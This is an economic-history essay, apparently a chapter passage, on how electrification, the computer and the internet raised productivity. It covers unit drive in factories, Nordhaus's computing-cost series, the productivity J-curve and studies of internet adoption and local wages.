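Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. At first they put the motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, two motors running on current from a dam upriver replaced the old engines. One of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The owners could now use cheap water power from a distance, but they organised the work inside the mill as before.

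In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. One department could run at night while the rest of the plant was idle, and a breakdown affected only one group. Shafts could also point in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

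Fuel savings gave factories little reason to switch to driving machines in groups. The switch typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a factory's production costs. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

The last step was to put a motor on every machine and remove the shafts, an arrangement called unit drive. It often saved little or no money on power. A motor driving a group of machines only had to meet the group's average demand, because the machines rarely all ran at full load at once. Separate motors each had to meet one machine's peak demand, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times as great. Lower spending on fuel, oil and belt repairs might roughly cover the extra cost of the motors.

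Unit drive was profitable because it let manufacturers build and run their factories differently. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. With no shafts overhead, cranes could move heavy pieces anywhere, skylights could let in daylight, and oil and dust no longer fell on the goods. Operators could run each machine at a steady speed that suited the job. A growing firm could add a room without rebuilding its power system. The United States Government Printing Office found space for forty more presses in the same building.

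In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive had often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. A 20% rise cuts the labour and equipment cost of each item by about a sixth. Power for the machinery made up perhaps a twentieth of total costs, so even free power could not have saved as much. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power.

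These reports deserve some skepticism because they came largely from engineers and from firms that had already chosen electricity, and disappointed manufacturers had less reason to speak at an electrical engineers' meeting. But the explanation fits the cost figures and the difficulty electric motors had in entering markets where steam was established. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, an article on an engineering history site, notes that motors could hardly compete there on energy costs and had to do something that steam could not easily do.

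### Why the gain came late

The economic historian Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why a major technology can be visible everywhere before it raises measured productivity. In 1899, seventeen years after Pearl Street opened, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, or 8% of those in towns. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Household lighting and factory motors each took about two more decades to reach 50%. David wrote that observers in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", echoing a famous remark about computers.

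The next table shows the motors' share of factory drive alongside two productivity indexes for American manufacturing (1879 = 100). All the figures are from Devine, who took the indexes from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
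| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from a rarity to the main source of factory power, yet output per hour grew slowly and output per unit of capital fell. In the following decade, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by 52%. Electricity's share of factory power grew no faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, so the way factories used motors might explain the change, but the number of motors cannot.

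Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used group drive and how many used unit drive. Devine inferred that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War, because engineers were still defending group drive in 1926 and few machines had been designed around a motor before the war. It is therefore plausible that unit drive spread at the same time as productivity surged, but the evidence is indirect.

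Several things delayed the last step. Most factories that used electricity before 1910 had to generate it themselves. Power companies became the main suppliers only after alternating current, large turbines and wider networks had made their electricity cheap. Purchased power ran about 36% of factory motor capacity in 1909 and about 57% in 1919. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and it rarely paid owners to scrap sound buildings full of working shafts. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

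David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give most weight to these old factories. Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, as firms built new plants designed for electric power. Thirteen of the 14 major industry groups did better than in the previous decade, which David and Wright take as a sign of a common cause. They also found that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

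They also argue that electricity was only part of the explanation. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers stayed longer in their jobs. Higher wages gave firms another reason to reorganise at a time when cheap power made it possible.

Steam and electricity spread slowly for different reasons. Steam engines had to become much more efficient before most users wanted one, but a mill that changed from water to steam could keep its shafts and layout. Electric motors were good enough for many factories by the 1890s, but widespread use had to wait many years for a supply network and for users to rebuild. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. A forecaster applying either figure to AI needs to know which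 of these causes is likely to recur.

### Three tests of electricity

Most writers treat electricity as the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Three groups of researchers have used patents, growth accounts and a comparison of countries to check whether it deserves that status, and all were at least partly sceptical.

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) studied patents from the 1920s that belonged to companies listed on the stock market. According to Petralia (2018), they rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Studies of this kind look at which later patents cite an invention. A common measure of generality is 1 − Σ*s*², where each *s* is the share of citations from one technical field. The score is zero if all the citations come from one field, and 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75, if they come equally from four. A general-purpose technology should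 prompt inventions in many fields, so its patents should score highly.

This is a reasonable test of whether electrical inventions led to other patented inventions, but a poor test of what happened in factories, because a manufacturer who moved his lathes into a better order had nothing to patent. Citations also miss most of the early influence of a patent from the 1920s, because American patents did not begin to list the earlier patents they drew on until 1947. The basic inventions in generators and motors were already decades old by the 1920s. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007), a Swedish reply, argues that patents cannot measure productivity effects, and reports a clear effect of electrification on energy productivity in industries that put electricity to several uses.

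To test the size of electricity's effect on productivity, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, rebuilt the American productivity record for 38 industries from 1899 to 1941, with better coverage of services and allowance for the changing quality of labour. Their estimates replace Kendrick's, on which much of the earlier work relied, and show slower growth. A 2017 working paper by Bakker and colleagues put productivity growth at about 1.3% a year and found that electricity's impact was greatest in the 1920s.

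Bakker and colleagues also tested the economist Robert Gordon's claim that a few great inventions, including electricity, drove the period's exceptional growth. In the abstract of an earlier version, they reject the idea that four such inventions caused most of it. If the four together did not account for most of the growth, electricity alone did not either. Its measured contribution still depends on how gains are classified. When a carmaker reorganises around electric motors, an accountant can record the gain under cars or under electricity.

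In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) asked whether electricity had the same effect elsewhere, using data they assembled on its use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. Many models of general-purpose technologies predict a productivity bonus as the technology spreads. Ristuccia and Solomou found no general bonus, and the gains varied widely.

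The sharpest disagreement is over the American surge of the 1920s. David and Wright and Bakker and colleagues agree that productivity growth was spread across many industries. David and Wright attribute that breadth to electricity, while Bakker and colleagues find more growth than the great inventions can explain. The comparison of countries counts against a simple electrical explanation, because other countries installed motors too. It fits better with David and Wright's full account, in which American firms gained so much because cheap power coincided with high wages and heavy investment in new factories, so electricity made the gains possible but did not guarantee them.

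The patent study measures something different from the other studies, so it conflicts with them less than it seems to. A technology can change production in most industries while its patents lead mainly to more patents in its own field. Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) found a similar division when they compared electricity with information technology. Electricity was more pervasive, but information technology clearly improved faster and produced more innovation.

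### Electricity on the four tests

Electricity passes the phenomenon test easily. Generators use induction, and motors use the force that a magnetic field exerts on a current. Steam engines and water wheels used neither effect.

The function test gives a mixed result. Gas already lit streets and steam already drove looms, so electricity's first two large markets were for tasks that older technology could do. Mills also sometimes used long moving cables to carry power over a distance. Devine argues that the real difference was precision, because a motor delivers the amount of power a machine needs, where and when it is needed. That could count as a very large refinement. But electricity also did things that no arrangement of shafts could do, such as carrying a voice along a wire or separating aluminium from its ore on an industrial scale. Most of what was new about electricity was not evident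 from its use in textile mills in 1890.

On the paradigm test, electricity looks like a new class. Designing a generator required knowledge of circuits and magnetism that steam engineers and steelmakers did not have, and electrical engineering soon had its own profession, university courses and large manufacturers. Perez's criterion of shared skills fits steel and electricity poorly, because expertise in steel furnaces did not prepare someone to design an electric motor. Her case for grouping the two has to rest on how they worked together in the economy.

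On present evidence, electricity most clearly does not pass the growth test. David and Wright credit the surge of the 1920s with launching, in many respects, a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. But *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the American electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and finds that productivity growth tended to be lower in that era and in the age of information technology than at other times. Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year over the long run since about 1870, both before and after factories electrified. Electricity may still have mattered greatly to that record, because growth might have slowed without it. Growth accounting cannot settle the point, since it divides up the growth that occurred and does not estimate what would have happened otherwise.

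## The electronic computer

The electronic computer was the first working machine that could carry out any procedure someone wrote for it, even though it relied on older technology. It needed electricity, and engineers built the first ones from parts that the telephone and radio industries already used. By the layered argument, that reliance should make the computer a refinement of electrical technology, but it doesn't account for the computer's new ability.

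### From punched cards to microprocessors

Jacquard's loom of 1804 used punched cards to control the pattern it wove, and a weaver could change the pattern by changing the cards. In the late 1880s the American engineer Herman Hollerith used cards to hold data instead. A clerk punched holes to record each person's details, metal pins passed through the holes and closed electrical circuits, and each circuit moved a counter forward. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that Hollerith's machine processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test in 1889. The machine could not subtract, multiply or divide, but the 1890 census mostly needed counting.

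The relay came from the telegraph and the telephone exchange. It is an electromagnet that opens or closes a switch. Because one relay can control the current to another, a network of relays can follow logical rules, such as closing one circuit only when two others are closed. In 1937 the American engineer Claude Shannon showed how to design such networks with the algebra of logic. Relay calculators soon followed, using only natural effects that telegraph engineers had used for decades.

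A vacuum tube can switch thousands of times faster than a relay because it moves only electrons, while a relay has to move a piece of metal. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army and unveiled in 1946, had about 18,000 tubes. Tubes were new to calculating machines, but radio engineers had been using them for more than thirty years.

The transistor passes the phenomenon test because it used a new effect. In 1947 physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, found that they could control a current inside a semiconductor crystal. In a computer, though, the transistor did the same job as a tube while taking less space and power. Designers could keep the logic of their machines, but several large tube makers lost the market to firms with no stake in tubes, such as Texas Instruments.

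Around 1959, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild worked out how to make several transistors on one piece of semiconductor. This integrated circuit used no new physical effect, but manufacturers no longer had to wire every part by hand. In 1971 Intel put a whole processor on one chip, the first commercial microprocessor. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, it had 2,300 transistors and by 2000 Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million, so the number doubled about every two years.

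Of these steps, only the transistor introduced an effect that was new to technology as a whole. Computers already existed by then, so whatever made the computer new must have been something else.

### One machine for every procedure

The gears of an adding machine determine what it can do. ENIAC was more flexible, but its operators set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches, which could take days. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a better arrangement, worked out with ENIAC's designers, in which the machine would store its instructions as numbers in the same memory as the data. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next. Some instructions send it to a different instruction if a condition holds, so it can repeat steps or choose between them.

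Suppose a machine can only add, subtract and check whether a number is zero, and someone wants to multiply 7 by 6. The program starts with a total of 0 and a counter at 6. It adds 7 to the total, takes 1 from the counter, and repeats these steps until the counter reaches zero. After six rounds the total is 42. The machine can therefore multiply without a part built for multiplying. With other instructions in its memory, it could sort names or play chess.

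The British mathematician Alan Turing had proved the general result in 1936, before anyone had built such a machine. He described a single imaginary device that could imitate any other device of its kind, given a description of it. This property is called universality, and it requires only a handful of basic operations. Real computers fall short of Turing's device because their memory is finite. A universal machine can follow any procedure, but Turing also proved that no procedure can solve certain problems.

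A computer can be universal without using electricity. In the 1830s the English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable computer made of gears and controlled by punched cards, though he never managed to build it. Electrical engineering made computers fast, reliable and eventually cheap, but the idea that made them a new kind of technology came from mathematics and logic, so a forecaster who traced only their physical parts would have missed it.

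The computer passes the function test because no earlier machine in use could take on whatever task its owner described. People could already follow written procedures, but the test compares a technology only with earlier technology. "Computer" was once a job title, and Turing modelled his device on a clerk working with pencil and paper. Computers are also much faster than people. In a test for Nordhaus, an ordinary Dell computer added a trillion pairs of five-digit numbers in 315 seconds. A clerk who took seven seconds over each sum would need more than 220,000 years. Many uses of computers, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather from equations, are worthless at the clerk's pace.

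The microprocessor came partly from the idea of universality. Busicom, a Japanese manufacturer, asked Intel for a set of specialised chips for its calculators. Intel's engineers instead proposed one general processor, with programs to make it behave like a calculator. Other customers could then buy the same chip and write different programs for it.

The paradigm test gives a less clear result, but the computer passes, mainly because of its software. Electrical engineers designed the hardware, and IBM, which dominated the early industry, had grown out of Hollerith's punched-card business and already had an established sales force. But knowing how to design a circuit was little help in writing a payroll system, and software became a separate profession with its own university departments and companies.

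### Two centuries of falling costs

Nordhaus wanted to know how fast computing had improved since people did it by hand. He set the speed of hand calculation at one unit, roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He collected data on the prices and performance of 253 devices.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he linked several together. For machines built up to about 1944, he used addition times. For later machines he used formulas that also account for memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles, then instructions per second, and finally benchmarks that time a computer on programs such as chess and file compression. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding the cost of running it.

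Because the index links a chain of different tests, large errors could build up over a century and a half. Nordhaus checked it against the Dell's measured speed at adding and multiplying, which made the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is very close on this scale. The series is weaker at its early end, where he found reasonably reliable figures for only 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies he looked into, and estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three.

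Between 1850 and 2006, computing became about 2 trillion times faster, and the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, or 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of this improvement came after about 1940. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion needed an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120.

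The next table shows how fast the cost fell in each period. It converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly falls.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

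The best statistical estimate puts the first break in 1944, although the data cannot rule out the years on either side. The slope changed most. The typical device of the 1940s was about 90 times as fast as the typical device of the previous four decades, but a calculation still cost more than a quarter as much because the new machines were so expensive. In 1950, a plot of the cost of calculation would have shown an old curve starting to bend as a new class of machine arrived.

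However, a change in the rate of improvement is not a reliable sign of a new class of technology. The transistor brought a new natural effect into computing in the 1950s, but the rate of improvement hardly changed. The cost of computing began its steepest decline around 1985, without any new kind of technology. Nordhaus points out that the gains in the last three decades of his series came from improving one design, von Neumann's stored-program computer, built with descendants of Intel's 1971 chip.

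The series also leaves out new functions, because it compares devices only on tasks they can all do. One modern benchmark includes a simulation of the forces between quarks, the particles inside protons. That simulation had no price in 1900 because nobody could have done it at any practical cost. Nordhaus concludes that the fall in price would have been even larger if he had priced a modern set of tasks throughout. A smooth curve of cost or speed is therefore poor evidence that a technology is only a refinement.

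### Solow's paradox and the revival of 1995 to 2004

For decades this progress was hard to find in national statistics. Solow (1987) wrote in his book review *We'd Better Watch Out*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973, but *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology) puts the rate from 1979 to 1997 at 1.2%.

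Computers added little to growth at first partly because they were a small part of the economy. Jack Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists this first among the common explanations he reviews. A kind of equipment adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of all capital and its rate of improvement. Nordhaus calculates that computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The same rate of improvement would therefore have added about 23 times as much to growth in 2000 as in 1945. Paul David compared computers with factory electrification and offered another reason for the delay, which was that firms had to reorganise before computers made them more productive.

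Productivity growth revived in about 1995. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to measure how much of this growth came from information technology. They found that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995 and 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2004. Information technology contributed about 0.8 percentage points in the first period and 1.5 in the second, which was roughly half of the growth in each period and half of the acceleration between them. Some of this contribution came from rapid improvement in the industries that made chips, computers and software, and the rest came from other firms giving their workers more of this equipment.

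This was a large effect by the standards of earlier general-purpose technologies. The 1.5 points were more than three times steam's peak contribution to British growth, on Crafts's estimates. They also came sooner, about 50 years after ENIAC.

From 2004 to 2012, growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.6% a year, and the contribution of information technology fell to about 0.6 percentage points. The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and extended beyond the United States. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to Australian economists, Chad Syverson (2022) counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

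### Was the revival a one-off?

Robert Gordon, whose claim about the great inventions Bakker and colleagues tested, thinks computers had less to offer than those inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of the century after 1870 transformed almost every part of life, including food, plumbing, lighting and transport, whereas computers mainly transformed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. Offices could replace typewriters, filing cabinets and paper catalogues only once, and most had done so by about 2004.

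In an earlier essay, Gordon asked readers whether they would rather keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or have every later device but give up the plumbing. Most people would keep the plumbing. This shows how valuable plumbing is, but it is weak evidence about future growth rates because it compares a decade of new gadgets with a system that took generations to spread.

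Gordon's point about offices is more serious. It would settle the matter if computers had a fixed function, as toilets do: once every house has one, there is no more to gain from installing them. But a computer is a universal machine, with no fixed list of uses. By 2004 offices had finished computerising only the work for which good software existed, and people can always write more. Universality does not guarantee that the next programs will be as valuable as the last ones, however, and the figures since 2004 support Gordon's view.

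### The productivity J-curve

A different reply is that official statistics misjudge productivity while firms are reorganising around a new technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, give the example of a company that moves its ordering online. It has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and teach its customers to use the new system. This work creates lasting value, but national accounts record little of it as investment.

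Suppose the company has 100 workers who each normally produce one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them work on the new system. When it is finished, the ten return to production, and the system lets the 100 workers make three extra units a year. This invented example shows how the error arises.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded productivity | True productivity |
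|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

In years 2 and 3, the statistician sees 100 workers making 90 units and doesn't count the ten units' worth of work they put into the system each year. In year 4, the statistician sees 103 units but doesn't count the system as an input. The system contributed three of those units, a 15% return on the 20 units the company invested. Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 14%, although the company was equally efficient throughout. Plotted over time, the fall and rise look roughly like a letter J.

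For a whole economy, official figures understate annual productivity growth by approximately *m* × *s* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ). Here *m* is the unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar invested in the technology, *s* is that recorded investment's share of output, and *g*ᵢ and *g*ₖ are the growth rates of the investment and the capital stock. If firms spend nine unrecorded dollars for each recorded one, recorded investment is 2% of output, and investment grows five points faster than the stock, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 points a year. When investment grows more slowly than the stock, they overstate it. When both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if unrecorded investment is large.

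The hardest part is estimating *m*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from stock prices. An earlier study found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, and they treat most of the excess over a dollar as the value of training and reorganisation. They assume a figure of $10 for software and hardware. The earlier estimate had a standard error of about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. Successful firms may also buy more computers and be worth more for unrelated reasons, in which case part of the excess does not come from reorganisation.

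On these assumptions, the corrections differ greatly between kinds of investment. Research and development needs hardly any correction, because firms have invested in it at a steady pace for decades. Computer hardware had passed its investment phase by 2016, so its effect was to make official figures slightly overstate growth. Software investment was still growing quickly, and the statistics missed much of what firms built around it. The final version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) puts the true level of American productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level, down from 22% in the 2018 version.

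The missing output is large, but it does not explain the slowdown. In the 2018 version, official productivity growth (output relative to labour and capital together) fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, while the corrected rate fell from 2.53% to 0.85%. The correction raised growth more during the boom than afterwards, so it widened the slowdown from 1.23 points to 1.68. This result depends on keeping *m* constant. Firms may have needed more reorganisation per dollar in later years, but nobody has shown that they did.

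Gordon could therefore accept the J-curve and keep his main conclusion. The computer has also failed the growth test so far on either set of figures. It raised output a good deal, but its clearest effect on the growth rate lasted about nine years.

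## The internet and the web

American firms began connecting to the internet in large numbers in 1995, just as productivity growth revived. Engineers had built the internet in separate layers so that they could change one without redesigning the rest. These layers make the internet an unusually clear example of what one technology needs from another and what it can add.

### How a web page arrives

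When a reader in Lisbon clicks a link to a page stored on a server in Toronto, the browser first looks up the server's numerical address in an online directory. The browser and the server then exchange a few short messages to open a connection and set up encryption keys, after which the browser can request the page.

The browser writes its request as a short text that names the page, following HTTP, the web's protocol, or set of rules for exchanging data. Encryption software scrambles the request. Software for the next protocol, TCP, numbers the data so that the server can put it in order and detect gaps. IP software then adds the addresses of the laptop and the server, which makes the data into a packet. The laptop's Wi-Fi hardware sends the packet to the home router as a radio signal.

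The router reads the destination address and sends the packet over the next link, perhaps an optical fibre. A dozen more routers may do the same before the packet reaches Toronto. They use only the address, and the encryption stops them from reading the request. The server then reverses the steps until its web software has the original text and can reply.

The reply is usually much longer. A packet normally holds up to 1,500 bytes, and addresses and numbering take up about 40 of them, so a page of 100,000 bytes fills about 70 packets. If a busy router discards one, the laptop reports the gap and the server sends that part again, so the reader sees the complete page a fraction of a second late.

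| Layer | What it provides to the layer above | What engineers have replaced |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP | The page the browser asked for, or an error code | Major new versions in 2015 and 2022 |
| Encryption | Privacy, protection from tampering and a check on the server's identity | Several older versions, after researchers found weaknesses |
| TCP | All the data in the right order, or a report of failure | The newest version of HTTP uses a different protocol |
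| IP | An attempt to deliver each packet to its address, with no guarantee | A second version runs alongside the first |
| Physical link | Transport to the next machine | Telephone lines, cable, fibre, Wi-Fi and mobile networks can all do the job |

A nested technology can have an important property that the layer beneath it lacks. IP doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive, but TCP, which runs on top of it, delivers data reliably by numbering it and resending whatever is missing. Encryption likewise keeps data private on cables that a stranger could tap.

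### Which layers can engineers replace?

Physical links are the easiest to replace. They only have to carry packets, so telephone companies could lay fibre in place of copper without anyone rewriting a web page. Software at the top of the stack is also easy to replace, since readers can change browsers whenever they like.

TCP was harder to replace because many networks contain firewalls that block unfamiliar protocols. Its newer rival, QUIC, in principle needs new software only in browsers and servers, but its designers had to get it past these firewalls. They did so by sending its data inside packets of an older, simpler protocol that most firewalls already let through.

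IP is the hardest layer to replace, because every computer and router that handles the data uses it. The version in use since the 1980s allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. In 1995, engineers published a successor with vastly more addresses. But a machine with only a new address can't communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so operators have to run both versions or translate between them. Three decades later, the old version is still widely used.

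The web therefore needs a physical link, but no particular kind. It is tied to IP mainly because everyone else uses IP, not because other rules for addressing packets would fail. One technology can depend on another in either of these ways, but only the second makes the lower layer difficult to replace.

### From leased lines to a public network

In 1969 the research agency of the US Defense Department connected computers at four sites in California and Utah. The network, ARPANET, ran on leased telephone lines but used them in a new way. A telephone call held a circuit open even when nobody spoke. ARPANET instead split messages into packets that shared the lines with other users' packets, which suited computers because they send data in bursts.

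Computer researchers developed packet networks that ran over the telephone company's wires. These networks used no new natural effect, so they fail the phenomenon test. There is a good case that they pass the paradigm test, because their designers came from a different profession and rejected a basic principle of telephone engineering. Telephone service was once the layer beneath packet networks, but many telephone companies now carry their customers' calls as internet packets, which partly reverses the dependence.

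By the 1970s some packet networks also used radio and satellites, and the different networks couldn't easily exchange data. In 1974 the American engineers Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a design for joining them, which developed into TCP and IP. ARPANET switched to these protocols on 1 January 1983, when it connected only a few hundred computers. A compulsory change of that kind would be almost impossible today.

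Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at the physics laboratory CERN, proposed the web in 1989 and released it to the public in 1991. In 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software, so anyone could use it without paying. The main American network for universities still restricted commercial traffic, but the government closed it in April 1995 and left private operators to carry the traffic. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, write that the commercial internet surprised most computer suppliers and their business customers in late 1994 and 1995. Bill Gates wrote his memo "The Internet Tidal Wave" to Microsoft's executives in May 1995.

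One could reasonably date the start of the internet to 1969, 1983, 1991 or 1995, and the choice greatly changes any estimate of how fast it spread.

### Is the web a general-purpose technology?

The web has the three properties that define a general-purpose technology for Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, even though it is also an application of the internet. Shops, banks, newspapers and governments all use it. It has improved from pages of text to complete programs that run in a browser, and it led to further inventions such as search engines and online auctions.

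*Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) reviews several stricter definitions, including one that requires a general-purpose technology to have no substitutes. The web would probably not meet that condition, because a phone app can show a bank balance or order a taxi over the internet without a web page. But Cave and colleagues drop the condition because electricity would fail it too. In the 1930s, British gas and electricity companies competed for the same household customers.

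They also discuss general-purpose technologies that are stacked on one another, a subject they consider immature. They suggest, among other things, defining such a technology by accretion. Under that definition, the internet and the web could be treated as one technology that grew.

Whether to count the web separately is therefore mostly a question of classification, though the choice affects any count of how often general-purpose technologies appear. On the function test, the web's claim to novelty is weaker than its fame suggests. In the 1980s, French households were already looking up telephone numbers and booking train tickets on Minitel, a network of small terminals that used the telephone system. The web let any publisher in any country offer this kind of service, which may be better described as a very large refinement than as a new function.

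### What adopters gained and what they had to change

Agrawal and colleagues argue that economists have focused on what general-purpose technologies have in common, especially the cost of co-invention, and have neglected how their benefits differ. The internet's co-invention costs were lower in large cities, where skilled staff were easier to find, but remote firms benefited more from the technology.

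To separate the two influences, they return to the 2000 survey of American business sites and group internet uses by difficulty and by whether each one connects a site to the outside world.

| Type of use | Example | Where adoption was more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, between sites | E-mail, web browsing | Smaller places |
| Simple, within a site | Internal web pages | No consistent difference |
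| Complex, between sites | Selling to other firms online | No consistent difference |
| Complex, within a site | Software for managing a firm's operations | Large cities |

In selling and buying online, the greater value of communication to remote firms seems to have offset the cities' advantage in skills. A forecast based only on co-invention costs would have wrongly predicted that cities would lead in both complex uses.

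The benefit also affects what adopters have to change. An insurer that sold policies through independent agents could spend money attracting customers online, only for an agent to sell them a competitor's policy. Insurers with their own agents faced less of this risk and adopted the internet faster. Other firms attracted a more varied set of customers by selling online, so they had to change their products as well as their software.

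In this account, AI's benefit is better prediction, so its adopters have to change how they make decisions. The economist Timothy Bresnahan argued in 2020 that only the large technology companies had gained much productivity from AI so far, because they could redesign whole systems around its predictions. Banks used it to detect fraud but left most of their procedures unchanged. Bresnahan wrote two years before ChatGPT, so his argument is better evidence of the kind of change AI requires than of how much firms have changed by now.

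### Where the economic gains appeared

Many people in the 1990s expected the internet to help remote places most. Forman and colleagues tested this using the same survey, which covered commercial sites with more than 100 employees. They counted a site as an advanced user of the internet if it had committed to at least two of seven kinds of application, including purchasing, customer service and technical support. They estimated the share of advanced users in each of 2,743 counties, adjusted for the local mix of industries, and compared it with the growth in average local wages from 1995 to 2000.

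Across all counties, advanced internet use had a positive but very small association with wage growth. In the average county, about 9% of sites were advanced users. Compared with having none, that share was associated with an extra quarter of a percentage point of wage growth over the five years, when wages grew by about 20%.

Advanced internet use was associated with much more wage growth in 163 counties that were already doing well in 1990 than in other counties. Each of the 163 had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that used information technology heavily. Wages there grew by 28.6%, and advanced internet use was associated with 6.5 percentage points of that growth. In the other 2,580 counties, wages grew by 20.5%, and advanced internet use was associated with only 0.2 points. Advanced internet use accounted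 for more than half of the difference in wage growth between the two groups.

Simple uses such as e-mail had no clear relationship with wages. This doesn't show that they were worthless, because nearly every site had them by 2000, which left few places without them for comparison.

Rich cities might have pulled ahead in the late 1990s even without the internet. Forman and colleagues controlled for many local characteristics, including migration, patents and internet use at home, and found that the link between the internet and faster growth in these counties began in 1996, soon after the commercial opening. That timing supports their explanation, but the boom in technology stocks occurred in the same years and also favoured prosperous cities. Wages also don't capture all the benefits. A rural firm that found a cheaper supplier online could have increased its profits or cut its prices without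 raising wages.

The published article, *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012), calls the result a puzzle because the internet was widespread but its economic benefits were not. Part of the explanation may be that the 163 counties had more older technology to build on. Their firms already owned many computer systems that they could connect to the internet, and they could hire people who knew how. These older layers of technology helped internet users most in places that already had more of them.

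### Do installed layers speed up adoption?

In 1995 an American household with a computer and a telephone line needed only a modem and a subscription to get online. This fits the investor Ruchir Sharma's argument that a technology spreads faster when its lower layers are already in place.

The best data for checking this are long records of technology use in many countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies across 166 countries. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the date from how use later grew. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then level off, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started recently. For steamships and motor ships, this method gave adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868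 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The method produced plausible and precise results for about two-thirds of the combinations of country and technology. The average lag was 47 years in the 2008 version and 45 in the published article (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). In the 2008 version, the lag was 118 years for steamships and motor ships, 57 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 8 for the internet.

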